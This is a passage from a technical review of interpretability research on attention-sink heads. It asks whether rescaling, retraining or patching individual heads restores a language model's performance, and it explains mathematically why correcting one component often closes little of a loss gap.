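Li also tried to predict which heads matter most when deleted, using dozens of properties of their attention patterns and weights, including the share of attention on the first token. None of the predictions worked in GPT-2, Pythia-410m or Llama 3 8B. This is consistent with the finding that heads with high sink scores are usually safe to delete one at a time. Most other heads are fairly safe to delete too, so the score is little help in identifying the few critical ones. A useful head may also seem expendable if later layers compensate for its removal.

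## Does rescaling individual heads restore or improve performance?

Rescaling many heads at once can greatly improve a model's performance on a particular task. Whether rescaling a single sink head can repair a damaged model is an open question, because there seems to be no published test that does this and reports the fraction of the loss gap recovered. The closest experiments mostly start from intact models and change many heads together. In these experiments, "rescaling" also refers to several operations that affect a sink head differently.

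### Four ways to rescale a head

If a head gives 90% of its attention to the sink at some position, its output there is $0.9b + 0.1c$, where $b$ is the sink's projected value vector and $c$ is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' projected value vectors.

| Operation | Output at this position |
|---|---|
| None | $0.9b + 0.1c$ |
| Double the whole output | $1.8b + 0.2c$ |
| Double the sink's value vector | $1.8b + 0.1c$ |
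| Lower the attention on the sink to 0.8 | $0.8b + 0.2c$ |
| Multiply all attention scores by 0.7 | $0.8b + 0.2c'$ |

The last row changes the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly a head spreads its attention. If two other tokens had weights of 0.08 and 0.02, multiplying all the scores by 0.7 would raise these weights to about 0.147 and 0.056. The ratio between them would fall from 4 to 2.6, so $c'$ is a different mixture from $c$.

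Lowering the attention on the sink leaves the mixture alone. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, multiply the first token's weight by a factor $\gamma$ and then divide all the weights by their new sum:

$$a'_{i1} = \frac{\gamma\, a_{i1}}{D_i}, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{D_i} \;\;(j > 1), \qquad D_i = 1 + (\gamma - 1)\,a_{i1}$$

This is the same as adding $\log\gamma$ to the sink's score before the softmax. For example, $\gamma = 0.44$ lowers the sink's weight from 0.9 to 0.8. Only the gate changes, because every other weight is divided by the same $D_i$.

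When $b$ is close to zero, doubling the output and lowering the sink's weight to 0.8 ($\gamma = 0.44$) both give $0.2c$ at this position. But at a position where the sink gets only 10% of the attention, doubling the output raises the content term from $0.9c$ to $1.8c$, while $\gamma = 0.44$ raises it only to $0.95c$.

Changing the attention can therefore repair damage that no output factor can. In the earlier example, damage raised the sink's score from 4 to 5, and no single $\lambda$ restored both the silent and the active position. Setting $\gamma = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ restores both exactly, because it subtracts the 1 that the damage added. Conversely, if damage halves the output projection, $\lambda = 2$ repairs it, but no $\gamma$ can where the gate is already fully open.

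Scaling the sink's value vector changes only the constant part of the output. Fu and colleagues found that zeroing this vector barely harms a model, which suggests that scaling it by other small factors would also do little, at least in intact models. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish changing how much attention a sink receives from changing what it carries.

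### Scaling the whole output

The closest published experiment to rescaling the output of single heads is *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025). It tested LongChat-7B, a model that accepts 32,000 tokens, on lists in which each line had a name and a number. The model had to report the number for one name. It was right 98% of the time with lists of 9,000 tokens but only 32% of the time with lists of 31,000.

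Deleting a single head, equivalent to rescaling it by 0, raised or lowered accuracy depending on the head, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. The effects were consistent at medium and long lengths. Applying a factor of 0.9 to the outputs of all the heads whose deletion had helped at both lengths raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%. Applying the same factor to the heads whose deletion had hurt made accuracy much worse, so the improvement depends on which heads are shrunk. The best result came from using 0.9 for the harmful heads and 1.1 for the helpful ones.

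This improved an intact model, and Lee and colleagues chose the heads on the same task they used to measure the gain. They do not report how many heads they scaled, whether these were sink heads, or what happens with a random group of the same size. All their scores on this task are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per length. If so, 32% is 16 correct answers and 56% is 28, so chance may have affected which of the 1,024 heads looked harmful.

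They also don't report scaling a single head by 0.9. If the effect were proportional to the fraction of the head removed, a head whose deletion adds 20 points would add only 2 points when scaled by 0.9. Most of the 24-point gain would then have to come from many heads acting together.

Scaling a whole head by a single factor may also be too coarse. In the head whose deletion helped most, removing one of the 128 coordinates raised accuracy by 12 points, most of the benefit of deleting the whole head. Removing some of the others lowered accuracy, so shrinking the whole head reduces useful coordinates along with the harmful one.

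Lee and colleagues then used gradient descent to learn a separate factor for each head from 50 artificial examples in the test's format. They also tried a version with a separate factor for each coordinate.

| Model and task | Unchanged | One factor per head | One factor per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, number lists, 31,000 tokens | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B, number lists, 16,000 tokens | 42% | 94% | 94% |
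| Llama 3.1 8B, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 2.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding common words, 64,000 tokens | 0.1% | 21.8% | 95.7% |
| LongChat-7B, questions on several documents (average score) | 23.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 |

On the longest lists, the 1,024 head factors in LongChat-7B worked as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, which trained about four million parameters. LongChat's MMLU accuracy fell only from 42.5% to 42.3%. Scaling alone can evidently improve performance a lot when a model already has an ability but its heads contribute to it in the wrong proportions.

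Only the last row uses factors from a different task, a set of trivia questions, and its gain from head factors is much smaller. Factors tuned for finding common words also transferred poorly to tracking the values of variables.

### Changing the attention on the first token

Han and colleagues come closer to testing single sink heads, although they change the attention on the sink rather than the head's output. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they multiplied the first token's attention weight by 1.5 in one head at a time and measured accuracy on four tasks. This helped in some heads and hurt in others, and the balance depended on the task. In most heads, the increase made the model better at classifying the sentiment of film reviews but worse at MMLU.

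The full method uses labelled examples to sort heads by whether this change helps or hurts, then applies one factor to all the heads in the larger group. It worked best when it changed 40% to 70% of the heads, or about 410 to 720 in this model. Average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.4% on seven classification tasks and from 58.8% to 61.5% on seven multiple-choice tasks.

Some of the biggest gains were on tasks where the model initially scored below chance. On one task with two possible answers, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 66.6%. The model may have been giving answers in the wrong form or favouring one answer, which is easier to correct than missing knowledge. Han and colleagues say that the method fixes formatting errors. The gain on MMLU, where the model started well above chance, was only 1.4 points.

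With the same 500 labelled yes/no questions, a small LoRA fine-tuning run raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.2%, while scaling the attention raised it to 82.4%. Doing both raised it to 83.6%.

All of these results come from intact models, with factors tuned on labelled examples of the task. Han and colleagues report that a version without labels, which picks the factor that makes the model's predictions most confident, does nearly as well.

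They also report that the method offsets part of the accuracy that a model loses when its weights are compressed to 4 or 8 bits. The same method improves the uncompressed model, so the gain may not come from repairing the damage done by compression. Suppose compression lowers accuracy from 70% to 66%, and tuning raises the compressed model to 69% and the original to 73%. The compressed model would have regained three quarters of the lost accuracy, but the gap between the two models would still be four points, because the tuning would have improved something unrelated to the compression.

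Han and colleagues show that changing $\gamma$ alters the difference between two non-sink tokens' weights more when the sink has a larger share of attention. But their calculation holds the original difference fixed, while a sink with a larger share leaves less attention for the other tokens. The strongest sink heads are therefore hard to change by adjusting $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the total weight on the other tokens rises by 0.17 if the sink started with 60% of the attention, by 0.08 if it started with 90%, and by only 0.01 if it started with 99%.

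Zhu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, got mixed results when they tried this one with several scaling factors between 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with the models prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Unchanged attention | Scaled attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3% | 74.8% |
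| Gemma-3-4B | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 56.2% | 56.8% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the reported standard deviations of one to two points. The tested factors included 1, which changes nothing, so picking the best factor on the test questions should never have produced a score clearly below the baseline. They may have chosen the factor another way, or the runs may have differed in other respects. The large gains on classification tasks don't seem to carry over to these benchmarks.

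### Changing the attention on later sinks

In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) lowered the attention on later sinks, such as full stops and line breaks, in Llama 2 7B Chat, but left the first token alone. They counted a token as a sink if it received more than five times the average attention, and they redistributed the removed attention to the non-sink tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

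Doing this in one head at a time raised MMLU accuracy in more than 76.8% of cases. The largest drop was 0.39 percentage points, about one standard error on MMLU. The test compared each change only with the unmodified model, so it can't show whether taking attention away from other frequently attended tokens would have helped just as often.

The final method, ACT, changes every head for which the change improved accuracy on a small sample from the datasets used for testing. With no examples in the prompt, it raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice datasets from 62.1% to 63.8%. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the gain was 2.6 points without examples but only 0.3 points with five. Some of the benefit may therefore come from helping the model understand the task, which examples also do. As in the other attention experiments, the models were intact before the change.

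### Changing the softmax temperature

Adjusting the attention temperature has closed nearly all of a large loss gap, though only by changing every head. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no explicit information about token positions, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On a collection of books, the model's perplexity was 14.6 at that length but 326.9 at about twice the length, where its heads spread their attention too evenly.

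Multiplying all the attention scores by 1.2 concentrated the attention and lowered the perplexity to 16.0. This closed 97% of the 3.1 gap between the model's loss before rescaling and its loss at the shorter length. Learning a separate factor for each of the 704 heads lowered the perplexity to 15.3 and closed 98% of the gap.

One shared factor helped so much because all the heads had a similar problem. The weights were undamaged, and the model failed only because the texts were longer than those it had trained on. The right factor depended on the text length. At about 8,000 tokens, perplexity was 514 with a shared factor of 1.2, 45 with a shared factor of 1.5, and 21 with per-head factors tuned at that length. In a similar model with rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, no shared factor from 0.8 to 1.4 extended the usable length.

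Wang and colleagues also found that the search for head factors usually failed when it started from the original setting but worked when it started from the best shared factor. This would make sense if concentrating one head's attention does little while the other heads remain too diffuse, but the researchers did not test heads one at a time.

### Repairing a model after further training

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to a language model and then training both on images and text. This can weaken the language model's ability with text. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, attribute this loss to damaged attention sinks. Unlike most of the experiments above, theirs has an original model to compare the damaged one with.

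When tested on their own, the language parts of six vision-language models scored lower than the corresponding text models on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions. Five scored between 1.8 and 9.6 percentage points lower, and the sixth scored 18.7 points lower. The loss was smaller when the text model had stronger sinks. The median sink weight in the text model's late layers was about 0.91 in the two least affected pairs and 0.56 in the most affected pair. The rank correlation between sink strength and loss had a magnitude of 0.97 for these six pairs and 0.88 for a larger set of 17.

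Two attempts to prevent or repair the loss failed. The first merged the weights of the damaged model with those of the original. None of the seven merge settings restored IFEval accuracy in the models with weaker sinks, and all but the two mildest made it much worse. The second added a normalization step for queries and keys before the image training, because the least affected models had this step from the start. One 3-billion-parameter model's IFEval score had fallen from 59.9 to 11 at the first check after the step was added.

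Neither attempt rescaled individual heads. Merging changes all the weights together, so its failure doesn't rule out a repair that targets the sinks. If training has weakened a head's attention to the sink, the repair would be to raise that attention with $\gamma > 1$. Multiplying the head's output would rescale everything the head adds but leave its attention on the wrong tokens.

It is also unclear whether weaker sinks cause the loss in performance. When Choi and colleagues followed a 3-billion-parameter model through training, most of the drop in its IFEval accuracy came in the first 1,000 steps, before its sinks weakened. Accuracy then partly recovered while the sinks kept getting weaker. This timing is evidence against weaker sinks being the main cause, at least in that model.

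After image training, InternVL3 gave just 0.005% of its late-layer attention to the first token, compared with 74% in its successor, InternVL3.5. The InternVL3 figure may also be misleading. Its corresponding text model is Qwen2.5-7B, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found tends to use the second token as its sink, so InternVL3's sink may never have been at the first position.

### Retraining sink heads in BLOOM

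In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, the independent researcher Schallon (2026) retrained sink heads instead of rescaling them. Schallon studied BLOOM, an older family of open-weight models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 139 of the 384 heads gave more than half their attention to the first token. Schallon considers these heads broken, although by the accounts given earlier many may be working normally.

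The method gives the selected heads new random query, key and value weights and sets their output projections to zero, so at first they add nothing. It then trains only these heads. After Schallon treated 147 heads in two rounds, only one head in the whole model was still a sink head.

Whether this improved the model depends on the text. Perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text, but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on 12 other prompts, a loss increase of 0.29. On general web text it rose from 32.4 to 74.1. A separate version trained on web text had a perplexity of 29.3 on such text, better than the original's 32.4, but its training and test texts came from the same portion of the dataset. That version also did worse on the 12 prompts.

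Schallon interprets this as specialisation rather than lost ability. That may be right, but then the improvement may come from extra training on one kind of text rather than from reviving the heads. This is consistent with another result. When Schallon also retrained 18 heads from another group, 14 of which were healthy, the training perplexity fell even further, to a low of 12.7.

The proposed cause of the sinks has a problem too. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score of each earlier token in proportion to its distance. For head $h$ of $H$, counting from zero, the penalty per token is

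$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

Schallon says that sink heads cluster at high values of $h$ because the penalty is steepest there, but the formula gives those heads the weakest penalty. With 16 heads per layer, the penalty over 500 tokens is about 354 for the first head and about 2 for the last. A simpler explanation is that the last heads can still attend to the first token from far away, while the first heads cannot.

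Even so, the experiment shows that training can move a head's attention away from the sink, which multiplying its output cannot do. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to the sink at every position, its output is $0.999b + 0.001c$. Multiplying that output by 1,000 would add a full $c$, but it would also add $999b$, which would overwhelm the residual stream unless $b$ is almost exactly zero.

Retraining changes the queries and keys, so the head can attend to the sink at one position and to a useful token at the next. It also changes the value and output weights, which determine the direction of what the head adds. In Schallon's second round, this meant training about a million parameters per head. Retraining can therefore repair more kinds of damage, but the head can also learn something that helps only on the training text.

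### A direct test of one sink head

A direct test would start with a damaged model with fixed weights, such as a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, and use the intact model as a reference. The gap in loss between the two models should be much larger than its variation between text samples. The sink heads should be selected in the intact model, on texts of a stated length, and the scaling factors should be chosen on different texts from those used to measure the final loss.

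The sweep then varies each head's factor separately, for example from 0 to 4, while all other heads stay at 1. With 1,024 heads, 11 factors and 100,000 tokens per run, it processes about 1.1 billion tokens. A single modern data-centre GPU could probably do this in about a day. Estimating the best factor from the head outputs or the gradient could narrow the range beforehand.

Testing so many heads will make some look useful by chance. Suppose random error in the recovered fraction has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Even if no head has an effect, the best of 1,024 independent results would typically show a recovery of about 3%. The final measurement on fresh text removes this bias if the head and its factor are fixed in advance.

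Several controls are needed to interpret the result:

- **A known fault.** Halve one head's output in an intact model. A factor of 2 must then recover 100% of the gap. This only works with a head whose halving raises the loss measurably, which may exclude many sink heads.
- **Random heads.** Run the same sweep on other heads from the same layers with similar output lengths. Otherwise a difference between sink heads and other heads may only reflect the size of their outputs.
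- **The intact model.** Apply the chosen factor there too. If it lowers the loss of both models by 0.02, it has improved the damaged model without repairing the damage.
- **Full replacement.** Replace the head's output at every position with its output in the intact model.

Comparing full replacement with the best rescaling helps show what is wrong with the head:

| Recovery from rescaling | Recovery from full replacement | Likely explanation |
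|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The head's output mainly has the wrong size |
| Small | Large | The output has the wrong direction, or its size is wrong by different amounts at different positions |
| Large | Small | The rescaled head makes up for damage elsewhere |
| Small | Small | Restoring this head alone is not enough |

Repeating the same sweep with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$ would show whether damage has shifted the head's gate. Reporting the loss separately for positions where the gate is open and positions where it is shut would distinguish the effect of the content from the effect of the constant.

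Finally, a joint sweep should fit the factors of all sink heads together and compare the result with a random group of heads of equal size. The interaction effect is the joint recovery minus the sum of the separate recoveries, and it can be large. Choi and colleagues disabled the largest weights in three normalization steps of Qwen3-VL. When they disabled one set at a time, the drops in IFEval accuracy added up to 20 points, but disabling all three together lowered accuracy by 44 points.

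## Why can correcting one component close so little of a loss gap?

A perfect correction to one component can leave almost the whole loss gap open, even if no later component reacts to it. Many other components may be damaged too, and their errors may add up or partly cancel. The model may also need several components to work at once before any of them helps. Rescaling a head also changes everything it does by the same factor, including the parts that still work.

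### Many small errors

Suppose damage adds an error vector $e_k$ to the output of each of $n$ components, so the residual stream ends up with a total error of $E = \sum_k e_k$. If the loss gap is proportional to $\|E\|^2$, correcting component $k$ leaves an error of $E - e_k$. The recovered fraction is

$$R_k = \frac{\|E\|^2 - \|E-e_k\|^2}{\|E\|^2} = \frac{2\,e_k\cdot E - \|e_k\|^2}{\|E\|^2}$$

If ten errors of length 1 are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), then $\|E\|^2 = 10$ and $e_k\cdot E = 1$, so correcting one closes (2 − 1) / 10 = 10% of the gap. If they all point in the same direction, then $\|E\|^2 = 100$ and $e_k\cdot E = 10$, so correcting one closes (20 − 1) / 100 = 19%. The first correction closes more in the aligned case because it also removes that error's overlap with the other nine. Each later correction then closes less, and the tenth closes only the last 1%.

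Squared error is only a proxy for the loss. It works best when errors are small and their first-order effects on the loss average out, with increases at some positions offsetting decreases at others.

Large models have far more than ten components. Llama 3.1 8B has about 820 sink heads. If their errors were equal, correcting one head would recover 0.12% of the gap in the orthogonal case and 0.24% in the aligned case. With a gap of 0.50, the loss would fall by about 0.001 at most. Rescaling a head would usually recover less, because it cannot correct an error in direction.

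### Errors that cancel

Suppose two components have errors of +3 and −2 along the same direction. The total error is 1, so the squared error is also 1. Correcting only the first component leaves −2, which raises the squared error to 4, a recovered fraction of −300%. Correcting only the second leaves +3 and raises the squared error to 9. Correcting both brings it to zero.

Both components are damaged in this example, and both corrections are right. A sweep over single components would still reject each correction, because the two errors offset each other and correcting one alone exposes the other. Such cancellation also occurs in the quantized Qwen3-32B described earlier, at least between whole layers.

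### Components that work only together

Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two components' outputs, $y = ab$, and the correct value is 1. If damage sets both $a$ and $b$ to zero, restoring either one alone recovers nothing because $y$ is still 0, but restoring both recovers the behaviour completely.

Correcting one component recovers more of the gap when the damage is partial. If both components work at half strength, then $y = 0.25$ and the squared error is 0.5625. Restoring one brings $y$ to 0.5 and the squared error to 0.25, which recovers 56% of the gap. A recovery of exactly zero therefore suggests that something else on the same path has failed completely, or that the component plays no part in the behaviour.

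### One factor for several jobs

A head may be polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in an early layer of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that the head helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours across a broad range of text. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability".

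The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write unrelated results in different directions, so later components can distinguish them without input from other heads. A rescaling factor can't adjust these directions separately because it multiplies them all equally.

Suppose damage halves this head's output for years and leaves its other behaviours intact. The years need a factor of 2 and everything else needs a factor of 1. Let $w$ be the share of the years in the loss's total sensitivity to the factor. Up to a constant, the added loss is

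$$w(\lambda-2)^2 + (1-w)(\lambda-1)^2$$

This falls from $w$ to a minimum of $w(1-w)$ at $\lambda = 1+w$, so the best factor recovers a fraction $w$ of the gap. If the years account for a third of the sensitivity, the best factor is 1.33 and recovers a third of the gap. If they account for 5%, it is 1.05 and recovers 5%.

A head with only one function avoids this conflict. Another head in the same model helps select answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also works on sentiment questions and dialogue. In each case it copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these are all one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

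Narrow tests can make a head look simpler than it is. For a third head, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all. A factor tuned on the city sentences could therefore have quite different effects on other text.

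### Restoring and damaging are different tests

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed why restoring a component in a damaged run can give a different result from damaging it in an intact run. Let $Y$ be a score for the model's output, where higher is better. The first subscript below shows whether the component is intact (1) or damaged (0), and the second shows the same for everything that reaches the residual stream around it:

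$$\text{restoring effect} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{damaging effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

The difference between the two is the interaction effect:

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The damaging effect is thus the restoring effect plus $I$. The whole gap also splits into three parts:

$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + I$$

The first part of the gap comes from restoring only the component, the second from restoring only everything else, and the third appears only when both are restored. If $Y$ is the negative of the loss, the recovered fraction is the first part divided by the whole gap.

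The earlier examples fit this scheme. All the values below are percentages of the loss gap.

| Example | Restoring one component | Damaging one component | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal errors, orthogonal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten equal errors, aligned | 19 | 1 | −18 |
| Errors of +3 and −2, first component | −300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Two components, both essential | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two components, either one enough | 100 | 0 | −100 |

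Restoring a component may not help even if damaging it has a large effect. Conversely, when two interchangeable components are both damaged, restoring one can repair everything, even though removing only that one from the intact model would do no harm.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction:

$$I = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's intact and damaged outputs, and $\delta_B$ is the same difference for everything else in the residual stream at that point. The symbol $^\top$ turns a column vector into a row. The matrix $\bar H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. It measures how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction depends on its position along another.

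The interaction is zero if the component doesn't change, if nothing else changes, or if the score responds linearly to the stream. It can be large when both changes are large and the response is strongly nonlinear. The loss alone can make the response nonlinear. With ten aligned errors, the model is linear, but squaring the total error creates an interaction of −18% of the gap.

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, the "damaged" run is an intact model reading a different prompt. The subtraction works just as well for a model with damaged weights, but the curvature formula assumes that the layers after the component are the same in all four runs. If damage has changed those layers, the interaction also includes that change.

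### What happened in GPT-2

The main experiment used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Each of the 1,000 prompts had a partner prompt with the same wording but new names, in which no name appeared twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) had already identified 26 heads that carry out the task.

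The table shows some of these heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. A positive number means the intact output gives a better score than the damaged one.

| Head | Role | Restoring effect | Damaging effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
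| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction head, helps detect the repetition | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Passes on information about the previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Damaging L8H6 or L5H5 hurt the model more than damaging any other head, yet restoring either one alone had almost no effect. L5H5 helps detect the repeated name, and its output matters only if later heads can use that information. Choosing which head to repair by how much the intact model depends on it would therefore have failed here.

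L5H5 is also an induction head, the type that looked like an idle sink head in Li's tests on ordinary text.

The restoring effect varied so much across prompts that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average. The averages are precise only because there were 1,000 prompts.

The two tests disagreed much less when the two prompts were similar, as the formula predicts. Across all of GPT-2 small's heads, the rank correlation between restoring and damaging effects was 0.996 on a grammar task where only one word changed from singular to plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the partner prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used entirely new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with entirely new names was 0.15.

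Tests on simple artificial models can fail to reveal the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. Researchers often use such models to check interpretability methods. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was essentially zero everywhere. These models keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components are mostly additive.

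### Groups of heads

The same problem arises among the components of a group. When several are damaged at once in an otherwise intact run, the total increase in loss is the sum of the increases each causes alone, plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, too many to measure.

Whether a group of heads helps or hurts can depend on which other heads are working. Ablating the 26 task heads in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the task heads work, since ablating only those 118 lowered the score by 1.44. Once the task heads are ablated, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name.

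From these numbers, we can also calculate the effect of restoring heads in a model with all 144 ablated. Restoring only the 118 other heads would widen the score gap by 29%, while restoring only the 26 task heads would close 61% of it. These separate effects add up to 32% of the gap, but restoring all the heads together closes 100%.

When two heads are ablated, the shares of the loss gap recovered by restoring each one separately can add up to less or more than 100%, depending on how the heads' functions relate. L5H5 and L8H6 work in sequence, so when one fails, the other contributes less. Ablating both raises the loss by 1.79, which is less than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. With both ablated, restoring only L5H5 recovers 32% of the increase and restoring only L8H6 recovers 40%, for a total of 72%.

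Two early MLPs in GPT-2 small have overlapping roles in another task, completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. Ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. When both are ablated, restoring MLP 1 alone recovers 53% of the loss in performance and restoring MLP 2 alone recovers 66%. These add up to 119%, so separate recoveries can't be read as shares of the damage.

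### When every patch works but no ablation does

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even without curvature or compensation. The model in the proof simply adds up its components' contributions, and the sign of the total decides between two answers. If component $i$ contributes $c_i(x)$ on input $x$, then patching it from input A into a run on input B changes the total by

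$$c_i(A) - c_i(B)$$

Deleting the component from the run on B changes the total by $-c_i(B)$. This change depends only on the component's value on B, while the first quantity depends on how the component differs between the two inputs, so neither limits the size of the other.

In the simplest example, two components each contribute +1 on input A and −½ on input B. The totals are +2 and −1, so the model gives different answers. Patching either component's value from A into the run on B raises the total from −1 to +0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Khemais shows that the same construction works for two or more components, if one adds a constant to keep the total on B at −1.

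The construction also shows that a patch's apparent effect depends on how it is measured. With ten such components, the totals on the two inputs differ by 15, and a single patch closes only 1.5 of that, or 10%, but still flips the answer every time. If a researcher measured accuracy, patching any one component would seem to repair the behaviour completely, although the error is spread evenly over all ten.

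Real transformers depart from this simple model because later components respond to earlier ones. In small trained transformers, Khemais measured how much ablating a head changed the output of the MLP in the same layer. The larger this interaction was, the worse the simple model predicted the ablation's effect (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 tests). There seemed to be a clean threshold in the first 14 tests, but it disappeared in the other 25.

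A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), tested for the disagreement between patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a larger model not trained for the purpose. It searched for heads and MLPs that handle indirect objects, using five versions of the task. The disagreement appeared in most of the five but was weak or absent in at least one. This small test suggests that the disagreement, which the theorem proves is possible, is also fairly common.

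### A search for one site behind a failure

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) looked for a local cause of a large failure and did not find one. The study taught frozen language models simple skills, such as shifting a number's digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was stored as 20 learned vectors placed before the input. The skills worked well alone. But when the models had to apply two in a row in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with at least 88.2% when a second call started from the first one's answer.

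The researchers first copied the residual stream from a working run into the failing one, at one layer and at selected positions. In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. The best place to intervene varied from case to case, which weakens the evidence for a local fault. When the researchers fixed one place per model, the copy beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases on a measure based on the first digit of the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a wider search over single places succeeded in one of eight cases.

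Copying the residual stream is also a much bigger intervention than correcting a head, because it brings in everything that all earlier heads and MLPs have added at those positions. In 12 of the 19 successes, the answer in the working run largely determined the right answer in the failing one, so the copy may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the computation.

In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, preventing four of the 336 heads from attending to the right-shift skill lowered the skill's success by 50 to 98 points. Doing the same to four random heads from the same layers rarely lowered it by more than 3 points, so the skill needed those particular heads. But restoring them wasn't enough to recover it, since copying their outputs from a working run into the failing one raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

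Their attention patterns also revealed little about the fault. When the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input, the skill almost stopped working, even though the heads they had identified still gave it at least 90% of their usual attention. So a head can keep attending to the right place even when what it reads there, or how later layers use the result, has changed.

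*When Skills Fail to Compose* cautions that a failed search rules out only the interventions tried and does not establish a distributed cause. The fault might be at an untested site, or the intervention itself might prevent recovery. For example, hiding the second skill from all later positions did not bring back the first skill in any of 22 cases. But this leaves an empty gap of 20 positions, and such a gap alone can suppress these skills.

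### When one component carries a large share

L9H9 in GPT-2 is the clearest example of a single head with a large restoring effect. Restoring it raised the score by 2.575, while ablating all 144 heads in the intact run lowered the score by 3.68. L9H9 is a late head that writes the right name almost directly to the output. Earlier heads have already determined which name to copy, so its intact output includes the result of their computation.

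Patching can insert this finished result, but rescaling can't, because the partner prompt doesn't contain the right name and no multiple of what L9H9 copies from that prompt would produce it. A large recovery from patching a late head may therefore reflect computation earlier in the model, and it is weak evidence of whether the head's own output is the wrong size.

One component can also account for a large share of the gap if its error is much larger than the others. If nine orthogonal errors have length 1 and a tenth has length 3, correcting the tenth recovers 9 / 18 = 50% of the gap. If all ten point in the same direction, it recovers 44%. With 819 other orthogonal errors of length 1, a single error would need to be about 29 times as long as each of them to account for half the gap.

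How much of the gap a correction closes also depends on how much of the model the component affects. In Llama 2 7B, a single early MLP creates the massive activations that 928 later heads read. If damage affected only that MLP, restoring it would correct the input to all those heads at once. A typical sink head does not affect the model as broadly.

Applying a single number across the whole model can close a large gap if every component has the same fault. In the model without position information, multiplying all the attention scores by one shared factor closed 97% of the gap.

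### How to tell the causes apart

The most direct check is to restore increasingly large sets of components and measure how much of the loss gap each set closes. The table shows the results that different causes would produce, assuming ten damaged components and squared error.

| Cause | One restored | Five restored | Ten restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, orthogonal | 10% | 50% | 100% |
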